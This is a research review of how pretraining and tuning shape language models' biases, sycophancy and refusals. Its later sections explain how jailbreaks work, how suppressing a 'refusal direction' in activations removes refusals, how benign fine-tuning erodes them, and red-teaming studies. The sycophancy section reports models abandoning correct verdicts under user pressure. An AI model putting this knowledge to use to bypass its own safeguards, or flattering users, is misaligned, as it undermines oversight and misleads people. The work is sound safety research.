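A model is more likely to express some opinions than others. In a base model, this bias comes from the training text. If most sentences about nurses in that text use "she", the model makes "she" the likelier continuation. It also tends to follow one insult with another, because insults in the training text are usually followed by more. Tuning adds a second source of bias, the preferences of the people who write example answers, compare outputs and draw up guidelines. A tuned model may show fewer of the prejudices found in internet text but still be a poor guide to what people think and do.

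### Toxic text and stereotypes

In *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026) gave matched pairs of models the openings of toxic and ordinary passages and scored the continuations with Perspective, Google's automatic toxicity detector.

| Model | Toxic output, ordinary prompts | Toxic output, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 20.3% | 98.8% |
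| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 2.6% | 62.8% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 21.7% | 99.5% |
| Mistral 7B, tuned | 4.7% | 79.3% |

Tuning removed most of the unprompted toxicity but much less of the toxicity in response to toxic prompts. The paper describes these percentages as average toxicity scores, which can't be right, because the Llama base model's maximum score on toxic prompts averaged 0.84, and an average score can't be higher than the average maximum. The figures are probably the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation, a common measure of toxicity. If so, a tuned model's 63% could include many prompts where only one of several continuations was toxic.

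Stereotypes are harder to measure in a base model. A common test, BBQ, asks multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups and checks whether the model relies on stereotypes to answer. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) reports that base models chose the right answer only 33% to 48% of the time when the text supplied it. Guessing would get 33%. The models' stereotype scores were close to 50, the neutral value. A model that guesses will look unbiased on this test, so a neutral score is weak evidence of what the model has learned.

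The same problem affects the stage-by-stage scores for Apertus 1.5, a family of open models from Swiss public institutions. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy on BBQ and on ToxiGen, which tests whether a model can recognise hateful statements about minority groups. It also reports a win rate for agreement with the project's charter, a published statement of the principles the models should follow.

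| Model and stage | BBQ | ToxiGen | Charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, after SFT | 62.9% | 53.8% | 33.4% |
| 8B, after reinforcement learning | 67.4% | 73.3% | 34.3% |
| 8B, after DPO | 67.8% | 81.9% | 56.8% |
| 8B, after charter training | 67.6% | 81.7% | 66.7% |
| 70B, after SFT | 65.7% | 77.7% | 41.7% |
| 70B, after reinforcement learning | 68.1% | 83.8% | 50.9% |
| 70B, after DPO | 80.5% | 86.8% | 72.2% |

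The smaller model's largest gain on ToxiGen, almost 20 points, came from reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Such training is unlikely to teach a model about prejudice, so part of the gain may just be better test-taking. The developers also used BBQ and ToxiGen to guide their choices during tuning, so these scores are somewhat inflated. The charter column directly measures the second kind of bias. The last stage trained the smaller model to agree with the charter and raised its agreement by another 10 points, while its scores on prejudice did not change.

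Filtering toxic text out of pretraining data may make a model harder to detoxify later. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) describes models that got 10% of their pretraining data from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. With the same adjustments to their internal activations, these models produced less toxic text than models pretrained on clean data, possibly because they had learned to represent toxicity more distinctly and so were easier to steer away from it.

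### Survey answers before and after tuning

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, used opinion polls to find which people a model's answers resemble. They took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research polls, on subjects from guns to personal relationships. For each question, they compared the probabilities a model gave to the answer letters with the answers of the US public and of 60 groups within it. The nine models, from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, are now of historical interest.

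Many of the questions offer a scale, such as "a great deal" to "not at all", so a near miss should count for more than an opposite answer. The similarity score is

$$A(D_1,D_2)=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{WD}(D_1(q),D_2(q))}{N-1}\right)$$

where $D_1$ and $D_2$ are the two sets of answer shares, $Q$ is the set of questions and $N$ is the number of options. WD, the Wasserstein distance, is the least movement along the scale that turns one set of shares into the other. If 30% of the answers on a four-point scale have to move by one step, the distance is 0.3 and the score is 1 − 0.3/3 = 0.9.

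The table compares OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-003, which the company had tuned with reinforcement learning.

| US group | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | −0.090 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 |
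| Income under 30,000 dollars | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of 100,000 dollars or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

In this study, OpenAI's tuned model, text-davinci-003, was less similar to every group in the table than the base model was. That includes liberals, although people often cite the study as evidence that tuning moved models towards them. Similarity fell most for conservatives and people on low incomes, so the group the model most resembled changed from moderates to liberals. The two models are not a strict matched pair, since OpenAI built text-davinci-003 on a later base model. AI21's tuned model changed much less. Its similarity to very conservative people fell from 0.805 to 0.778, and its similarity to liberals stayed at about 0.79.

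The general fall occurred because text-davinci-003 gave one option a probability above 99% on most questions. Its answers implied, for example, that more than 99% of people approved of Joe Biden. They resembled the most common views of liberals and moderates, without the disagreement within each group. Karouzos and colleagues later measured this kind of narrowing on contested questions.

The score falls sharply with such unanimity. Suppose people split 60 to 40 on a yes-or-no question. A model that gives the majority answer 99% of the time scores 0.61, while a model that splits its answers evenly whatever the question scores 0.90. This scoring may explain some of the base models' advantage. OpenAI's ada scored higher than the far larger davinci for all seven groups in the table. When the researchers told the models which group to imitate, most of the others matched that group somewhat better,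 but ada did not. Both results would make sense if ada's answers depended little on the question.

The raters are an obvious possible explanation for the shift between groups. OpenAI's tuned models were most similar to liberal, well-educated and well-off people, which roughly fits the contractors who worked on InstructGPT, many of whom were young and had college degrees. Hardly any of those contractors were over 65, and that age group was among those the models represented worst. However, the base models also represented older people poorly, so the raters can't be the whole explanation. Santurkar and colleagues do not claim a causal link, because OpenAI had not published who rated answers for its commercial models.

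### Can a model stand in for a crowd?

Researchers who replace survey participants with a model need its simulated people to differ from one another in the way real people do. Random variation isn't enough, because identical simulated people would still give varied answers if each picked a colour at random.

Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, tried to separate variation between simulated people from variation within each person's answers. They had models simulate 150 people, each of whom was asked twice which colour goes with each of 199 words. For each word, they subtracted the typical difference between one person's two answers from the typical difference between people, then divided the result by √2. If those differences are 20 and 40 units, the score is 14.1. A score near zero means that different people's answers differ about as much as one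 person's two answers. Human participants scored 15.8 on average, and no model scored close to that.

Models with preference training generally scored lower than models without it. The difference was statistically clear but only about half a point. In a second task, people and models judged which of two animals or politicians was more similar to a third. From people's answers, the researchers estimated that people held more than one concept of 69% of the politicians and 43% of the animals. Most of the models fell below both figures and did not show more disagreement about politicians than about animals. Persona descriptions and higher temperatures did little to close the gap. Putting random or scrambled text before the question increased variety more than a persona did.

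Murthy and colleagues conclude that alignment reduces diversity compared with "base or instruction fine-tuned counterparts", but their results cover only the instruction-tuned ones. Four of the five comparison models were instruction-tuned. The fifth, the Llama 2 base model, gave so many invalid answers that the researchers left it out of the results for both tasks. The study therefore supports a modest effect of preference training, with the Gemma models as a partial exception, but doesn't show how diverse a base model's answers would have been.

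### Predicting what people do

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart avoided the problem of invalid answers by having models predict single decisions. Their 10,050 human decisions come from four kinds of game that last several rounds:

- In bargaining, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money that loses value as they wait.
- In negotiation, a buyer and a seller haggle over a price, and either can leave to deal with someone else.
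- In persuasion, a seller who profits from every sale describes a product, and over 20 rounds the buyer decides whether to believe the description.
- The repeated matrix games are ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does, or of a coordination game in which the players prefer different outcomes.

The researchers gave each model the rules and the record of the game so far, then compared the probabilities it assigned to the permitted decisions, such as "accept" and "reject". A model's score was the correlation between its predictions and what people did. A comparison counted only if both models put at least 80% of their probability on permitted decisions and at least one reached a correlation of 0.3. Of the 480 possible comparisons (120 matched pairs across four games), 235 met both conditions.

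The table gives the number of comparisons each side won. The last two rows are separate tests with no repeated play.

| Human decisions | Base model won | Tuned model won |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The base models' large lead in the repeated games shrank but remained when both models in a pair got the same prompt format. The wording of the prompt mattered even less. Across ten versions, tested on bargaining and negotiation, the base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons. They won 105 of 108 with the version that asked what a human would do, so tuned models apparently don't lose just because they answer for themselves. The base models' advantage also grew with model size. In bargaining, the median gap in correlation was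 0.22 for models under 3 billion parameters and 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion.

The result reversed in the one-shot tests, which covered 2,416 matrix games that people played only once (about 93,000 decisions) and 1,001 choices between two gambles. Tuned models won 4.1 to 1 on the games, with a majority in all 12 game types, and 2.2 to 1 on the gambles.

A similar reversal appeared within the repeated games. Tuned models won the first round of bargaining 61 to 32, before the players had any history, but base models won 82 to 4 from the second round on. Tuned models also won the first rounds of negotiation (39 to 33) and persuasion (30 to 23), although margins that small could easily be due to chance.

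### Does tuning teach how people ought to act?

Shapira and colleagues argue that tuning makes a model *normative*, meaning that it predicts what people approve of, whereas a *descriptive* model predicts what they do. Raters reward fair, cooperative and socially appropriate answers. Over several rounds, people also bluff, retaliate and hold grudges, and preference training makes the model less likely to produce such behaviour. People have less opportunity for this in a single round, so they stay closer to the norm and the tuned model predicts them well.

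As evidence, the researchers calculated the Nash equilibrium of each one-shot game, a set of strategies in which neither player would gain by switching alone. People's choices correlated with the equilibrium at 0.62, compared with an average of 0.41 for the tuned models' predictions and 0.28 for the base models'.

Tuned models did not lose everywhere, as they should have if tuning had simply damaged their knowledge of human behaviour. Overconfidence doesn't explain the results either, because extreme probabilities would also hurt a model's predictions of one-shot games, where the target is the share of people who chose each option.

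Familiarity is harder to rule out. One-shot matrix games are common in textbooks, and a tuned model may be better at recalling the textbook answer. Shapira and colleagues accept that this probably contributes. This explanation also fits their theory fairly well, since a textbook answer is a kind of norm.

Another possible explanation does not involve norms. From the second round on, the prompt contains the earlier moves, often including the person's own decisions. Base models are trained only to continue text such as this, so they may be better at predicting that a player who has rejected three offers will reject the fourth. Tuning may weaken that skill in favour of judging each offer on its merits. This would explain the change after the first round equally well. Researchers could test the two explanations by showing models a person's earlier choices between lotteries, where there is no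 opponent to retaliate against. If base models then became the better predictors, that would suggest their advantage comes from using the history.

The word "normative" also covers two different standards, rational play in game theory and behaviour that people consider kind or fair. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium is to betray the other player, which a rater would be unlikely to call cooperative or fair. Closeness to equilibrium is therefore evidence that tuned models lean towards rational play, but not that they lean towards kindness, as the study's explanation for the repeated games requires. A direct test would check whether tuned models' errors in those games lean towards acceptance and cooperation.

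The human players faced language models as opponents, and some knew this was possible, so games between people might turn out differently. Whatever the mechanism, a base model is the better one to try first for simulating a long negotiation, while a tuned model is probably better for isolated choices.

### Telling users what they want to hear

Sycophancy is changing an answer to please the user when the user has offered no new evidence. Researchers usually blame tuning, since raters like answers that agree with them. Huang and Cai (2026) tested this explanation in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* by following 30 open models through 741 checkpoints, most of them from pretraining.

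In one of their test cases, a narrator puts peanuts in a friend's cookies because the friend is deathly allergic to nuts. The researchers write the assistant's first verdict themselves, "wrong" in some runs and "acceptable" in others, so every checkpoint starts from the same place. The user then offers an opposing opinion or a neutral remark, and the model gives a second verdict. The measure is

$$S=\frac12\sum_{r}\big(\mathrm{flip}(r,\text{opposing})-\mathrm{flip}(r,\text{neutral})\big)$$

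where $r$ is the first verdict and $\mathrm{flip}$ is the probability that the second verdict differs from it. The neutral remark matters because models often change their verdict without any pressure. At the end of the first stage of Olmo 3's pretraining, they did so 46% of the time.

At that point Olmo 3 7B scored 0.24 for sycophancy. Two thousand steps into mid-training, after the developers had introduced instruction data, it scored 0.59. The finished base model scored 0.54. Tuning then lowered the score for the chat model and raised it for the reasoning model, by about 0.15 at most. So the base model was already highly sycophantic, but not because of ordinary web text alone. Part of the rise may also reflect a growing ability to follow a conversation, which a model needs before it can defer to the user.

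Other models developed differently. K2-Horizon 3.7B gave in to users from its first public checkpoint. The first version of Apertus 8B rose from 0.10 as a base model to 0.27 after SFT, which is closer to the usual account that fine-tuning makes models give in. Across 29 models, the median change from the base model to the released one was 0.11, counting increases and decreases alike.

Which answers a model changed under pressure depended more on its tuning than on its base model. Huang and Cai first predicted a released model's concessions from its answers without pressure, then tested how much of the remaining error they could remove by using its earlier checkpoints or related models. For six released models that had been through SFT and DPO, the base model removed at most 15% of that error on the moral questions, while the model's own DPO checkpoint removed 85% to 98%. A differently tuned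 model from the same base removed at most 44%. On the peanut story, an opposing opinion raised the chance of a changed verdict from 12% to 94% in Hermes 3, but only from 49% to 60% in Meta's own tuned version of the same Llama 3.1 8B base. Someone checking a model for sycophancy therefore can't rely on tests of other models tuned from the same base. The tests used only verdicts with two options, on 240 moral cases and 240 factual claims, so longer conversations could show other patterns.

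### Cognitive biases

Models also show biases familiar from psychology, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, asked whether these biases come from pretraining or from tuning. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo 7B and T5 11B, three times each on their own instruction data and three times each on the other's, then measured 32 biases in every resulting model. Models with the same base had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data, which suggests that the biases come mainly from pretraining.

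The models separated more clearly by base model than by instruction data, but the separation was weak. On a scale from −1 to 1, where higher values mean more distinct groups, grouping by base model scored 0.10, compared with 0.03 for instruction data and 0.01 for random grouping. OLMo and T5 have different architectures, which could explain some of the separation by base model. A check on Llama 2 and Mistral models, which other developers had fine-tuned on two shared datasets, gave the same ordering.

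The phrase "planted in pretraining" could mislead, because the base models showed almost no bias on the three tests that motivated the experiment. The table gives their scores. Zero means no bias, and a negative score means the opposite of the human tendency. The certainty effect is an excessive preference for sure outcomes, and belief bias is judging an argument by whether its conclusion sounds true.

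| Bias | OLMo, base | OLMo, tuned | T5, base | T5, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

Itzhak and colleagues suppose that pretraining leaves a latent bias that tuning brings out. This is plausible and resembles the argument that tuning mostly selects among things a model has already learned. But a base model that can't do the task will also score near zero, as on BBQ, so we can't tell from the low scores whether the bias was there before tuning.

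Itzhak and colleagues' conclusion and Huang and Cai's finding that tuning determines where a model gives way to its users can both hold, because the two studies made different comparisons. Itzhak and colleagues compared descendants of different base models and used only supervised fine-tuning. Huang and Cai compared descendants of the same base model and found that most of the final pattern usually appeared by the end of DPO. Models from one base can be similar across many biases and still differ on particular questions after preference training.

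## Why are tuned models harder to jailbreak?

Developers don't normally train base models to refuse requests, so strictly speaking there is nothing to jailbreak. A base model given the first lines of a threatening letter will usually write the rest, just as it would continue a recipe. Tuning teaches a model to refuse certain requests, and a jailbreak succeeds when the model complies with one of them anyway.

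Jailbreak resistance is awkward to compare between base and tuned models. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) scores attacks only on requests that a model refuses before the attack, because a failure on any other request might come from a lack of ability rather than a lack of resistance. If a base model seldom refuses, this method leaves few requests to test it on.

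Counting unsafe answers is not a very reliable way to compare jailbreak resistance, since base models often ramble and automatic judges handle nonsense badly. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes a small Qwen model that researchers fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions until it answered safety questions with single characters. The safety classifier LlamaGuard labelled many of those answers unsafe. Some of the harmful output that researchers attribute to base models may be equally meaningless.

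### Refusals without tuning

Base models sometimes refuse harmful requests. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, gave 100 harmful requests to three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and Meta's first LLaMA 7B) and their chat versions (Vicuna for LLaMA). A program counted an answer as a refusal if it opened with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". On average, the base models refused 48% of the requests and the chat models 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were not simply failing to answer.

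Base models may have learned to refuse from chatbot text in their pretraining data. But LLaMA 1, whose web data dates from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, still refused about half of the harmful requests, so chatbot text can't be the whole explanation. Its refusals were short and blunt, however, while Vicuna's were long and moralising. When Kissane and colleagues adjusted LLaMA 1's activations to produce more refusals, the model often claimed that it didn't understand the request or wasn't capable of it, which they call "incompetent refusals".

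A base model's refusal rate depends heavily on the character that the prompt sets up. Kissane and colleagues laid out each request as a conversation between a user and an assistant, and people in ordinary text often decline harmful requests. In a similar test described in the discussion under the post, Pythia 12B, an older open base model, refused 13% of the time. When the prompt also described an assistant who gives helpful, detailed and polite answers, the model refused every harmful request, though many of the refusals were incompetent. One commenter pointed out that a base model would probably predict fewer scruples from a henchman than from an assistant. Kissane and colleagues advise against relying on their exact figures.

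No later study appears to have repeated the comparison across several model families. The closest is *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026), which tested OLMo 2 1B on 60 harmful requests at successive stages of tuning. The base model rarely refused, while every checkpoint from SFT onwards refused nearly all the requests. OLMo 2's mid-training data included instructions, but many were older language tasks that were unlikely to contain refusals, which may explain the difference from Qwen and Gemma.

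Developers can also deliberately add such behaviour to a base model. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) tested base models on harmful text completions before any SFT. Attacks succeeded 9.89% of the time against an ordinary base model, and 2.92% and 1.01% of the time against two versions whose pretraining text included reflections on safety.

Tuned models also vary widely in resistance, because developers put very different amounts of safety data into tuning. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) tested six tuned models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters on plain harmful requests, without any jailbreak attempt. DeepSeek-7B-Chat refused 57% of them, while three of the other models refused more than 99%.

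### Does resistance grow with size?

Anthropic ran an early large test of how tuning affects resistance. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, recruited 324 US crowdworkers to hold conversations with a model and get it to say harmful things. The workers made 38,961 attempts on models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. Each size came in four versions:

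- The plain model was a base model with one example conversation in its prompt.
- The prompted model had 14 example conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.
- The filtered model generated 16 answers, and a preference model (another name for a reward model) picked the two least harmful.
- The RLHF model had been through reinforcement learning to raise the same preference model's scores.

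At every turn, the worker saw two answers and chose the more harmful one. Workers rated their own success from 0 to 4 at the end of each conversation, and the preference model separately scored the worst answer in it.

In the preference model's scores, only the RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew. This is the paper's best-known finding, but the RLHF models had trained to maximise those scores, and each larger model had learned from a larger preference model. The workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size for any version, though they are also rather noisy. When three reviewers rated a sample of the conversations again, agreement was only 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, or 0.49 when the researchers reduced each rating to success or failure.

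On both measures, the filtered models were generally the hardest to attack, although the largest RLHF model matched them on the preference model's scores. Ganguli and colleagues suspect that the filtered models did well partly by being evasive. The prompted models were not much harder to attack than the plain ones on either measure, even though the URIAL experiments showed that a good prompt can recover much of a tuned model's helpfulness.

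Howe and colleagues looked for a trend across many more model sizes. They fine-tuned Pythia and Qwen2.5 base models to sort text into two classes, such as spam and ordinary email, with no safety training. They then used programs to search for text that would make the model misclassify an input when added to it. On film reviews, the attack worked nearly always on the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time on the largest. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million.

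The pattern was steadier in tuned Qwen2.5 chat models, where each larger model, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, was better at resisting attempts to make it answer harmful questions. Howe and colleagues attribute this to safety training, because larger models in their experiments also learned more from each training example of an attack. This is plausible, but the untuned models did a different task, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tuning.

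Larger tuned models can also be easier to jailbreak. Among small tuned models, *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) found that two attacks written in meaningful language worked better on larger models, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.50 between model size and attack success. More capable models are better at following complicated instructions, including those in a jailbreak prompt.

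Tests of deployed systems suggest that the developer's effort matters more than the model's size. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker reports that some providers' latest models take about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours, and attributes the difference more to investment in safeguards than to capability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. According to its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the expert time needed to do so has been rising for some models and kinds of request. Deployed systems can include filters outside the model, so these times don't measure the effect of tuning alone.

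### From recognising harm to refusing

To refuse a harmful request, a model must at least distinguish it from a harmless one and change what it writes as a result. The ability to distinguish them seems to come largely from pretraining, and tuning mostly supplies or strengthens its effect on what the model writes.

Each layer of a language model produces a vector of activations for each token. In *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers on these vectors in base and chat models from five families. After the first few layers, the classifiers separated harmful requests from ordinary ones with over 95% accuracy. They did about as well on base models as on chat models, so the information needed to tell the requests apart is present before tuning.

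The classifiers' task may have been easy, though. The harmful requests came from published safety tests, while GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the ordinary ones, so the classifiers could have distinguished some requests by style. Accuracy was already close to 80% after the first layer, when a model has done very little processing. The paper's term for what the classifiers detect, "ethical concepts", therefore seems too strong.

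To see what tuning adds, Zhou and colleagues passed activations from the middle layers through the part of the model that turns its final activations into words. In a Llama 2 chat model, ordinary requests produced positive words, and harmful requests produced negative words or the beginnings of a refusal. The base model produced the same kinds of formatting words for both. Its activations contained information that distinguished the requests, but this did not yet lead it to answer them differently.

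One paper reports that, across seven chat models, those whose middle layers gave more consistent results tended to be harder to jailbreak (a correlation of −0.81 between consistency and attack success). For plain harmful requests, it reports a correlation of −0.52, but the values in its table give one close to zero, so the link between consistency and resistance is uncertain.

Models that have lost some of their refusals provide stronger evidence that recognizing a harmful request and refusing it are separate. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned eight chat models on harmless data such as general instructions, code and mathematics problems. In 84 of the 138 resulting models, the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose by at least 10 percentage points.

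For each original chat model, they trained a classifier to separate harmful from harmless requests, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. They did this at the last token of the request and at the last token of the chat template, just before the answer begins. The table gives the median separation between harmful and harmless requests as a share of that in the original model.

| Where the classifier was applied | Models that kept refusing | Models that refused less |
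|---|---|---|
| End of the request | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Just before the answer | 0.87 | 0.38 |

At the end of the request, the distinction between harmful and harmless requests was intact in every model, including one that answered 92% of harmful requests. Just before the answer, activations for harmful requests had moved towards those for harmless ones. Less separation remained in models whose compliance had risen more (a correlation of −0.87). Within a single model, activations had moved furthest for the harmful requests that it answered.

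The contrast also held when Cao and colleagues used requests of matched length and requests from new sources, although the classifier performed worse on the new sources. Their results make it unlikely that these models had lost the information needed to recognize a harmful request. They don't prove that the change in activations causes the loss of refusals, because a classifier can find information that the model doesn't use.

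### The refusal direction

Experiments that change the activations provide causal evidence. Researchers calculate a chat model's refusal direction by subtracting its average activations on harmless requests from its average activations on harmful ones. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) showed that suppressing this direction largely stops the model from refusing, while strengthening it makes the model refuse harmless requests too.

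An appendix to the same paper compares chat models with their base versions on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. In the base models, too, activations pointed along the refusal direction for harmful instructions and much less for harmless ones. The paper concludes that tuning reuses a direction that pretraining created. The comparison shows how base models represent the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, but not whether they use that distinction to refuse.

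Kissane and colleagues tested this by intervening in the base models. Strengthening the direction made them refuse over 88% of harmful requests. Suppressing it almost eliminated refusals in the base versions of Qwen and Gemma, so tuning apparently strengthened a mechanism that those models already had. Suppressing it worked on Vicuna but not on the LLaMA 1 base model. Either LLaMA 1's refusals depended on something else, or the model was too weak for the method to work.

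Labunets found no working refusal direction in the base OLMo 2 1B model. One was present after SFT, and suppressing it had a larger effect at the later checkpoints. Models therefore differ in how much of the refusal mechanism exists before tuning. The amount of assistant-like text in the pretraining data may explain the difference, but no one has tested this by changing only that text.

Later stages of tuning don't always make a model harder to jailbreak. Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI) describes experiments in which preference training made an Olmo model more likely to comply with harmful requests, including ones framed as fiction or as hypothetical questions. The near-perfect refusal rates of OLMo 2 1B don't contradict this, because Labunets measured them on plain requests.

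It is surprising that a single direction has so much influence when harmful requests have so little in common. Labunets traces this to the examples used for tuning, many of which begin a refusal with the same words. If $f_k$ is the share of refusals that begin with token $k$, the quantity

$$\frac{1}{\max_k f_k}$$

measures how widely the training targets are spread. It is 1 if every refusal begins with "I", and 16 if the refusals are divided equally among 16 opening tokens. When the value is low, examples about quite different subjects all push the model's activations in much the same way.

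To test this, Labunets trained copies of the chat version of OLMo 2 1B to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using between 1 and 16 different openings. He compared the copies at the point where each first refused at least 60% of the time. With more varied openings, the activations were less concentrated, and suppressing one direction removed fewer refusals. He used one small model and didn't test suppressing several directions at once, so the results are better evidence for the explanation than for varied wording as a defence.

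Many jailbreaks may work by weakening the link between recognizing a harmful request and refusing it. Zhou and colleagues found that early activations still distinguished jailbreak prompts from ordinary requests, while the middle layers no longer gave clearly negative results. However, their classifier had learned jailbreak prompts as a separate class, so it may have detected the odd format these prompts often have rather than the harm. *HARC* (2026) reports that the directions for harmfulness and refusal diverge most in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and proposes that some jailbreaks exploit this gap.

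Results by type of harm fit this account. In the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), the share of unsafe answers without an attack ranged from 1.56% for violent crimes to 20.31% for sexual content. Under attack, the range narrowed to 14.78–22.66%, as the rate for violent crimes rose by 15 points and the rate for sexual content fell slightly. If attacks weaken a refusal mechanism that many subjects share, they should increase unsafe answers most where that mechanism had been preventing the most. The benchmark didn't examine the models' activations, so this remains an inference.

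### Which weights carry refusal?

Activations show what a model computes for a particular request, but researchers can also test which of the weights changed in tuning produce the refusals. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied selected weights from a safety-trained model into a model with the same architecture but without that training, so any new refusals must come from the copied weights.

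The study used two pairs of models. The first was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and RealSafe-R1-7B, which is the same model after safety training on about 15,000 examples. The second was the base model Llama 3.1 8B and a safety-trained model made from Meta's instruction-tuned version of it. Neither pair shows the effect of safety training alone on a base model, because the starting model in the first pair had already learned to reason from another model's output, and the models in the second also differ by all of Meta's tuning.

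For each of three benchmarks, the researchers kept up to 30 harmful requests that the safety-trained model refused and its counterpart answered. They made hybrid models by copying either the attention weights, which move information between tokens, or the weights of the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which process each token's vector separately. In other tests they copied both kinds of weight from half of the network's layers. They read all the answers themselves. The table shows how many of these requests each hybrid model refused.

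| Pair and copied weights | TwinPrompt | SGXSTest | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealSafe, attention | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| RealSafe, MLP | 19 | 17 | 27 |
| RealSafe, first half of layers | 8 | 11 | 10 |
| RealSafe, second half of layers | 9 | 11 | 18 |
| Llama, attention | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama, MLP | 21 | 4 | 17 |
| Llama, first half of layers | 18 | 2 | 10 |
| Llama, second half of layers | 0 | 2 | 0 |

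The MLP weights transferred at least 2.7 times as many refusals as the attention weights in every test. A second test of the RealSafe pair on 100 new requests gave a similar result, with 61 refusals from the MLP weights and 8 from the attention weights. However, the MLP layers contain at least four times as many weights as attention does in both architectures, so copying them transfers much more of the model. Copying an equal number of weights of each kind would be a fairer test.

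The attention and MLP weights also seem to work together. The safety-trained RealSafe model had refused all 100 requests during selection, but the two hybrids together refused at most 69 of them. Refusing the other 31 or more therefore seems to require both kinds of weight, though some of those results may have changed by chance because the researchers sampled the answers.

Zong and colleagues then divided the MLP weights into blocks of four layers and copied them one block at a time, always adding the block that increased refusals the most. Layers 8 to 11 came first in all six searches, one for each combination of pair and benchmark. The researchers conclude that refusal is concentrated there, about a third of the way through the network. But this block led by only one refusal in four searches, and in the other two it tied on refusals and came first because its other answers were safer.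 On the 100 new requests, it produced 13 refusals, compared with 11 for the next best block.

Such a consistent ranking is unlikely to be pure luck, but it is weak evidence that one block accounts for most of the refusals. The tests on half of the network also gave conflicting results about depth. In the Llama pair, nearly all the refusals came from the first half of the layers, while in the RealSafe pair the second half contributed at least as many as the first.

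Copying more safety-trained weights did not always increase refusals. On 30 TwinPrompt requests, the RealSafe hybrid refused 24 after the researchers copied six of its seven MLP blocks and 19 after they copied all seven. Five of the six searches included a drop like this. This suggests that the weights adapted to one another during tuning, so copying only some of them can have unpredictable effects. The researchers selected requests on which the two models disagreed, so the counts measure how much of that disagreement the weights transfer, not general refusal rates.

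### Same tuning, different weak points

If tuning builds on distinctions learned in pretraining, two base models should end up with different weaknesses even after the same tuning. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo et al., 2026) tested this with models of one billion parameters. The researchers started from 75 base models, three for each of 25 pretraining datasets. The three differed in their random starting weights and in the order of the data. The researchers then tuned every base model twice on the same safety data, changing only the order of the examples.

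Each of the 150 tuned models answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. For every pair of models, Chang and colleagues calculated the correlation between the prompts' success rates on one model and their success rates on the other, correcting for sampling noise.

| What the two tuned models share | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same base model | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining data, but different training runs | 0.811 |
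| Neither | 0.779 |

Which prompts work on a model depends much more on random variation in its pretraining run than on the data. When two models were tuned from the same base, the most effective of 91 attack templates was the same for both 67% of the time. This fell to 27% for models whose bases came from separate pretraining runs on the same data. Replacing the safety data with a different public collection barely changed the gap between the first two rows of the table.

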